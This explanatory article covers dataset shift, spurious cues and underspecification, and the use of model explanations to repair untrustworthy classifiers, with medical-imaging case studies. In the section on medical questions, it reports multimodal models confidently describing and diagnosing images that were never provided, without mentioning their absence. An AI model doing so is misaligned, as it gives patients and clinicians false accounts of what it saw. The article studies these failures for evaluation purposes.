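# Dataset shift, and using explanations to repair untrustworthy models

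## What dataset shift is, and what counts as an explanation

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Developers usually set aside some of the examples they collect and test the trained model on them. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Because the test and training examples come from the same collection, they share the same peculiarities. High held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of good performance in use only to the extent that the new data resemble the collected data, and often they do not. For example, if a hospital buys a different scanner or a disease becomes rarer, a diagnostic model that tested well can start making mistakes that the test did not measure.

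*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, proposed that explanations of a model's predictions help people see how to make an untrustworthy model trustworthy, for example by "removing leaked data or changing the training data to avoid dataset shift". Trusting a model here means expecting it to behave reasonably in deployment, which is different from trusting a single prediction. Much of the later disagreement over this proposal depends on which kinds of shift and explanation people have in mind.

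### How the data can change

Write x for an input, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, and y for its label, such as "cat" or "flu". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that each input occurs together with each label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions at the two stages:

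P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

They wrote partly to make the terminology consistent. Researchers had been publishing on dataset shift under names like "changing environments" and "fracture points", and their definitions of "covariate shift" contradicted one another.

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

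Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input among examples with a given label. The common types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the cartoons look very different from the photographs.

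In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, more of the people in a waiting room have flu, but those who have it show much the same symptoms as earlier flu patients.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. The textbook's example is soft drinks, which go by different names in different parts of the United States, so a translation system that is right in one region can be wrong in another.

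Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie these definitions to the direction of cause and effect. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift is for problems where the label produces the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. The distinction matters because label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well, so anyone who monitored only P(y | x) would mistake it for concept shift.

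Suppose a diagnostic test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy ones). Its developers evaluate it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its positives are correct. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom only 5% are ill. It flags 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only about 32% of its positives are correct. The disease looks the same, and the test's sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are all still 90%. A positive result is less likely to be correct at the clinic because a smaller share of the patients are ill.

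Doing the same calculation in odds shows how to repair the predictions. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. A doctor who knows how common the disease is in the clinic can correct every prediction with one multiplication, without retraining the model. An explanation of the prediction would help little here, because the model gives the same answer to the same symptoms, for the same reasons, however common the disease is.

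Concept shift is harder. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, the deployment data look exactly like the training data, so no method could detect the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats concept shift as the hardest type for any learning system and one that requires further learning, possibly from new labelled examples. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought the problem impossible to solve when both factors change at once.

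As the cat-and-dog case illustrates, meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without some assumption about the shift (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*). Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but critics have found them too narrow for common tasks. Every repair therefore needs somebody to decide what stays fixed. The 2016 proposal can be understood as getting this decision from a person, who knows without any statistics that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

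### Leakage and spurious cues

Ribeiro and colleagues mention data leakage alongside dataset shift, and the two are easy to confuse. Data leakage occurs when the training and test data contain information about the label that is absent in deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues' example, from earlier work on leakage, is a patient ID number that correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other features, whether the patient took drugs for it. That information does not exist yet for a new patient, and where it does exist, the prediction is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and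 the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. It is also called a "shortcut" or a "Clever Hans feature", after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model relies on that correlation. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by how the data was collected. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative sample of nature would contain that correlation. If only the waterbird pictures had a photographer's signature in the corner,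 more careful sampling would remove the correlation.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found that very few of the machine-learning papers in its first sample of 65 relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it was socially harmful. The definition above is the one about generalising, and a correlation can be spurious by that definition but not by another, or the reverse. Bell and Wang give the example of night brightness and tidal range, which rise and fall together because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides from night brightness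 fairly well for as long as the moon exists. The choice of definition matters for any method that relies on people reading explanations, because a reader can often tell at a glance whether a cue is relevant, but whether it will hold up in deployment depends partly on data the reader may never have seen.

The three ideas overlap but are not the same. A leaked ID number or a spurious cue involves dataset shift, because the feature is correlated with the label in training but not in deployment. Shift can also occur without a leak or a cue, as in the diagnostic example, where the disease became rarer. Leakage, in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense, can occur without shift. If copies of the same record are in both the training set and the test set, the test score is too high even when deployment data follow the same distribution. Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set from the wrong population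 as leakage, and in that case leakage means much the same thing as dataset shift.

One case from Dive into Deep Learning combines all three. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without using any signs of the disease. Age was a spurious cue, the recruitment had leaked the label into the samples, and the students came from a different population from the men the test was meant for. Dive into Deep Learning, some of whose authors had advised the company, says conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

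### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure how much harm a spurious cue does, researchers group the examples by class and by the value of the cue, so that wolves without snow form one group. The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of the largest and smallest groups among the 4,795 training images, and the other two sizes follow from the 95/5 split.

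| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | about 1,057 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | about 184 | 3,498 |

Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across these four cells. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The failure barely affects the average because some cells are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so if the average is weighted by those proportions, misclassifying 40% of them lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

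Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy in deployment, whatever the proportions of the same four groups. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. This guarantee holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, and only if somebody already knows which cue to use for the columns.

The table also shows why a spurious cue can involve more than one type of shift. The bird is always visible, so the background doesn't affect a picture's correct label, and a new mix of backgrounds is covariate shift. For a model that uses only the background, the same change alters the relation between input and label. In training, about 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds. If every bird were equally likely to appear on either background, the figure would be 23%, the share of waterbirds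 in the collection.

Some groups can be missing from the training data. For one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Two of the four possible groups, wolves without snow and huskies with snow, therefore had no examples. Importance weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, cannot help with an empty group, so someone has to collect new examples, such as photographs of wolves on grass.

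### Kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is a human-readable account of what a model's prediction or behaviour depends on. Four kinds matter here.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. If the model had relied on the patient ID, the ID should have appeared in the list, and a doctor would find that absurd. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

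Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to a prediction or behaviour. If a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the highest-scoring examples might be a few photographs of wolves in snow. These examples are the explanation, and someone can inspect them and, if necessary, remove them from the dataset.

A counterfactual example is a copy of an input, altered just enough to change the model's prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how comparing the copy with the original reveals the features behind the decision. If painting out the snow changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", the model was relying on the snow.

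The remaining kind of explanation describes concepts that the model represents internally. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as "snow" or "female", and is unrelated to concept shift. A researcher can choose a concept and measure how strongly the model's predictions respond to it. Another method, which doesn't require choosing a concept first, is to train a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents the model's internal activity using a few active features at a time, and people then try to name each feature.

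These explanations lead to different repairs. Researchers can use a feature attribution to choose a feature to delete, or a training-data attribution to choose examples to drop or relabel. They can also add counterfactual examples to the training set with correct labels. If an explanation identifies a concept inside the model, they can suppress it there without changing the data. This goes beyond what Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind, and people disagree about whether it is better than changing the data. They also disagree about whether explanations reveal flaws that nobody suspected, and whether the resulting repairs work better in deployment than methods that estimate the shift and correct for it without explanations. Another question for language models is whether a person reading explanations can repair a training set far too large for anyone to read.

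## How differences between training and deployment data make models fail

To train a classifier, developers usually choose a loss function, which penalises each prediction for being far from the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to lower the average penalty on the training examples. Any feature that helps to predict the label gains influence, because relying on it lowers the average. It doesn't matter why the feature and the label go together. A hospital's marker on an X-ray counts for as much as a shadow on the lung if it predicts the diagnosis equally well.

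### A worked example

Suppose a model has to sort photographs of animals into two equally common classes, using two features. The real sign, the animal's shape, points to the right class 90% of the time, both in training and in deployment. The background is a spurious cue. It agrees with the label 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in deployment, which is no better than tossing a coin. Suppose also that the two features go wrong independently of each other. Out of 1,000 photographs, the average numbers are:

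| | Held-out test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Both features right** | 855 | 450 |
| **Only the background right** | 95 | 50 |
| **Only the shape right** | 45 | 450 |
| **Both wrong** | 5 | 50 |

On the held-out test, a model that uses only the background scores 95% and a model that uses only the shape scores 90%. A developer who trusts the test will pick the background model, which then scores 50% in deployment, where the shape model would still have scored 90%. A larger test set would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, because the background would still agree with the label in 95% of the held-out photographs.

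Using both features does not solve the problem either. Logistic regression, a standard method, adds up the evidence for each class, giving every feature a weight. If each feature counts as +1 or −1 depending on the class it points to, the weights that minimise the average loss here are the log odds that the feature is right:

background: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94  shape: ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20

When the features agree, the model predicts with 99.4% confidence. When they disagree, it follows the background with 68% confidence. It therefore makes the same decisions as the model that uses only the background, and has the same accuracy of 95% on the held-out test and 50% in deployment. No other way of combining these two features would score higher on the held-out test. In deployment, the features disagree on half of the photographs, and the model is right on only 10% of those.

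The held-out test contains some evidence of the fault, because the background is misleading in 50 of its 1,000 photographs. The background model gets all 50 wrong and the shape model gets 45 right, so their worst-group accuracies are 0% and 90%. Only a developer who already suspects the background would calculate these accuracies. Developers also use held-out data to choose a model's settings and to decide when to stop training, and Delzer and Bender point out that those data often contain the same cue.

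### Simplicity bias

In this example the cue was more predictive than the real sign. Neural networks can also prefer a less predictive cue if it is simpler, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with white swans and bears. A rule based only on colour is simple and works for most pictures, but not for polar bears. A more complex rule based on shape could be almost perfect.

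Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. They then built datasets that contained both simple and complex features. In one, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled the digits among the images and left the vehicles in place, then did the reverse. The networks were reduced to guessing when the digits were shuffled but did essentially as well as before when the vehicles were, which showed that they had relied only on the digits.

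In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple one. In such a case, simplicity bias lowers accuracy even on data from the training distribution. Averaging several networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs, two common ways to make networks more reliable, did not remove the bias.

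It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found a milder pattern when the simple feature was informative only for some subgroups. The networks used the simple feature for those subgroups, but the complex features kept some of their predictive power. Many real cues are like this. For instance, a watermark may appear on only some of the photographs in a class, so the network has to learn something else to classify the rest.

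### Underspecification

The background model won because it scored higher, but training can also go wrong when good and bad models have the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. These models may behave differently in deployment. Something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, can determine which model a developer gets.

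One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, a transmission rate of 0.3 with an infectious period of 10 days fits the data, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. The model predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the same time at the peak if the period is 10 days, but less than 5% if it is 2 days. More early case counts would not show which forecast to believe.

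D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored about 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

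D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different probabilities for the new one. Language models that had to work out whom a pronoun referred to all had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. Underspecification also occurs in models that aren't neural networks. They built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated variants. Performance on British test subjects was only weakly related to performance on a non-British population, with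 a rank correlation of 0.135.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model can reach the best held-out score only by using the spurious cue. The 95/90 example is a structural failure. So is the skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' judgement that might not be visible in the skin, so ignoring it would lower held-out accuracy. The wolf and husky photographs of Ribeiro and colleagues are closer to underspecification, because the animal and the snow each separate the training classes perfectly, and simplicity bias can then lead a model to use the snow.

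Repairing a structural failure lowers accuracy on held-out data, the test that most developers use. In the 95/90 example, the better model scores five percentage points lower. When a pipeline is underspecified, a developer can in principle require a model that ignores the cue without losing any held-out accuracy.

### Measured failures in medical images

Some of the clearest early measurements of these failures came from medical imaging, because hospitals use different machines and see different patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score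 than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai achieved an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital, which helped because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. When the researchers tested the trained model on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

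A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It partly used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Restricting a model to one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's machines and had fewer pneumonia cases.

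Zech and colleagues then tested directly whether the difference in prevalence made the model more likely to use the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the prevalence at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
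| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the lowest score on the familiar hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, the same reversal as in the 95/90 example, but with real X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between familiar and new hospitals was statistically significant for every unbalanced set and absent for the balanced one.

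Models trained on a single hospital's data performed about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, within the wide margin of error, so moving to a new hospital did not always cause a measurable drop. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those elsewhere, because software marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model that recognised Mount Sinai X-rays could therefore be learning partly how that hospital's X-rays were labelled, which adds some concept shift to the comparison.

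*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets to measure such shifts more widely, including photographs from wildlife cameras, satellite images, online comments and computer code. One dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The model has to detect whether a patch contains tumour, and half of them do. Networks trained on patches from three of the hospitals had an average accuracy of 93.2% on other patches from the same slides, 84.9% on patches from a fourth hospital and 70.3% on patches from a fifth, which was chosen because its images were the most visually distinctive. Earlier work had identified the stains that laboratories use to colour tissue as the main source of variation.

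Accuracy can fall on new data because of shift or because the new examples are harder. To tell which had happened at the fifth hospital, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the problem was a lack of training examples from that hospital rather than the difficulty of the patches. The same kind of check gave the opposite result for records of police stops in New York. Models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and locations, but training on those groups specifically did not reduce the disparities, which the researchers attributed to noisier data.

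Koh and colleagues also found that some of their Camelyon17 networks did well at both the familiar and the new hospitals, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them. Across most of the benchmark, however, the results of repeated training runs did not vary much more on shifted data than on familiar data. The researchers suggest this may be because they trained on several hospitals, cameras or regions at once and chose models using data from a different one. This is some evidence that varied data can reduce underspecification.

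Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets because performance dropped sharply on them, so the datasets do not show how often shift causes harm. They left out datasets where performance hardly fell, including several with shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, in many cases, models' accuracy on held-out data similar to their training data correlates strongly with their accuracy on shifted data. Every model can still lose accuracy while the ranking stays much the same, so developers have a reason to prefer the model with the better test score but not to expect that score in use.

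Health models for other kinds of data failed too. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) found in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* that a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on another collection of images, and a lung-sound classifier's fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope. Random guessing among the lung-sound classifier's four classes would have done better, so its errors must have been systematic. When the researchers gave the skin model photographs of faces, it classified every one as a vascular lesion.

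A model's performance can drop on new data even when the data comes from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, studied a model for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set, from the same institution, that ran until January 2022.

### Medical questions without the image

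Many newer systems are multimodal models, which take both text and images and can answer questions about a scan without special training for the disease involved. Researchers test them with multiple-choice questions, and the wording of a question can be a spurious cue, much as an image's background can. Removing the image is a simple way to check for this.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models with and without the images that accompany medical questions. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. The second score is not alarming by itself, because a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis. They therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it,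 while guessing among five options would give 20%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is safer but lowers its benchmark score.

GPT-5 apparently got some of the extra points by learning which sets of answers go together, perhaps from seeing the questions online. Without the image, its score fell to 32.0% when the researchers reordered the options, and to 20% when they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With the image, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9%, so it was also using the image. In a smaller test of 40 questions, the researchers replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

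Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the images more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that they were missing. When asked for diagnoses from nonexistent scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result, and its common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. In deployment, a failed upload could lead to such a diagnosis without any warning to the patient or doctor.

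When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. This somewhat overstates the models' dependence on text, because guessing also earns points. On Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, for example, random guessing would have achieved 30% of GPT-5's accuracy. It is also hard to tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares a model's answers with and without the image, treats the comparison only as an indirect sign.

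For their strongest evidence about testing, Asadi and colleagues trained a much smaller, text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that could be hard to tell from the reference ones. The training and test questions came from the same collection and shared textual patterns, so the model could score well without the X-rays.

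These benchmark stress tests show that a high score can't establish that a model reads scans well, but they do not measure how often the models misdiagnose patients. Specialised medical models have a similar problem. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) gave four of them an image with two captions and asked which was correct. The models did not reliably understand the images, despite excellent results on standard medical questions.

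### What more data has and has not fixed

Training on more data has made models considerably more robust. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
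|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT did far better on every kind of unusual image, though its size may have contributed as well as its data. Underspecification remained, however, as BiT's results varied about twenty times as much between runs on images with altered contrast as on ordinary photographs, even though all runs started from the same pretrained network.

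More data from the same source may not stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. A complex feature is worth including only when there are enough examples that it removes more bits from the corrections than it adds to the model's description.

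In the 95/90 example, encoding each photograph's label takes about 0.29 bits for a model that has learned only the background, and about 0.17 bits for one that has also learned the shape. If describing the shape takes 10,000 bits, learning it reduces the total number of bits after roughly 87,000 photographs. The model's decisions would still follow the background even after it learned the shape, because the background remains the more reliable feature in the training data however many photographs are added. Marty and colleagues also predict that in some conditions more data makes a model less robust, because it gives the model enough examples to learn complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

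More varied training data helps when it breaks the link between the cue and the label. A single slide from the fifth hospital improved the Camelyon17 results by 12 points, after more than 300,000 patches from other hospitals had not been enough. But adding a second hospital with a very different rate of pneumonia gave Zech and colleagues' networks a new cue. The pooled model scored no worse in Indiana than the single-hospital models, and possibly better, but its test score was a much poorer guide to its performance there.

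Multimodal models are improving too. Gu and colleagues found modest gains from one generation to the next even under their stricter tests, though the models remained brittle. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, a paper from October 2026, tested whether models could judge the alignment of medical images. Only the most recent leading models did well in most of the tests. When the images were presented as contours, the best accuracy without task-specific training was 75%. Smaller models trained for one alignment task equalled or beat the leading models on it, but did worse when the task changed.

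## The case for showing people a model's reasons so that they can fix its inputs

Someone has to identify a spurious cue before they can break its link to a label. People often know enough to do this, as with the snow behind the wolves or the patient's ID number. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people can't apply this knowledge when they see only a model's predictions, because a correct prediction looks the same whatever the reason for it. Once people can see the reasons, they can reject the bad ones and learn which cues to remove.

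The same argument can justify choosing the model with the lower test score. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a website wants readers to keep coming back but can't measure this when it tests a recommendation model. A model that favours clickbait might score highest, but someone who saw how heavily it relied on clickbait could reject it because such articles may drive readers away.

For this to work, the explanation has to reflect the model's actual reasons, and the reader has to recognise a bad one. Removing that reason also has to improve the model in deployment, which needs separate evidence.

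### The asthma rule

The idea is older than LIME. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem in a large medical project from the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, designed to learn readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

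The researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account on an American Association for the Advancement of Science website. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

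The rule was therefore correct for the patients in the data, including the held-out ones. It would have been dangerous if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, because those patients would have lost the care that had kept similar patients alive. Using the model would have caused concept shift, since the same symptoms would then have led to a different outcome. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model is good for health insurers and needs repair only before anyone bases treatment on it. People who read a model's explanations therefore need to know what the model is for, as well as some medicine.

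The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by deleting the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They decided against the networks because they were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive intensive care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. With logistic regression, the researchers could read every weight and change the one for asthma.

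Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that is both readable and accurate, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a graph of how one feature, such as age, changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair of features. Each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise an average patient's risk from 11% to about 25% or more.

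The model had an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), which averages many decision trees. It had learned the asthma pattern too. Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had likewise received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph looked odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

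An expert can repair the asthma term by setting its graph to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. At zero, the model treats asthmatics like otherwise identical patients without asthma, which still underestimates their risk if they go home. To redraw the graph, the expert must decide how much asthma raises the risk. A doctor may be sure that it does without knowing by how much, and the data contain little about asthmatics who did not get intensive treatment.

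Caruana and colleagues warn that deleting the feature and retraining can change the remaining graphs when features are correlated. Wheezing, for example, is also in the dataset and could take over part of the asthma pattern. They did not test a repaired model on patients, so the case is much stronger evidence that readable models expose dangerous patterns than that editing the models makes their predictions safe.

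### Letting users correct the explanation

Editing a medical model takes a doctor, but Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether people with little or no programming experience could correct a simpler model. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the user how it made a prediction, and the user corrects the system by editing that explanation. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, call it the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive machine learning, where users help to build the model.

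The prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey and baseball. It used naive Bayes, a method that multiplies together how likely each word in the message is under each topic. It estimates these probabilities from word counts:

P(word | topic) = (virtual count + actual count) / (sum of both counts over all words)

The virtual count is normally 1, which stops a word that has never occurred under a topic from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug let users change it. Someone who knew that "goalie" was a hockey word could drag a bar upwards, and the program would behave as if the word had occurred in more hockey messages. Users could also add words to the model's list or delete them.

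Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that had started with only ten labelled messages. Forty of them could see and edit explanations as well as label more messages, while the other 37 could only label. The first group labelled an average of 47 messages and the second 182, yet the first group's classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the second group's. (F1 combines the share of a topic's messages that the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

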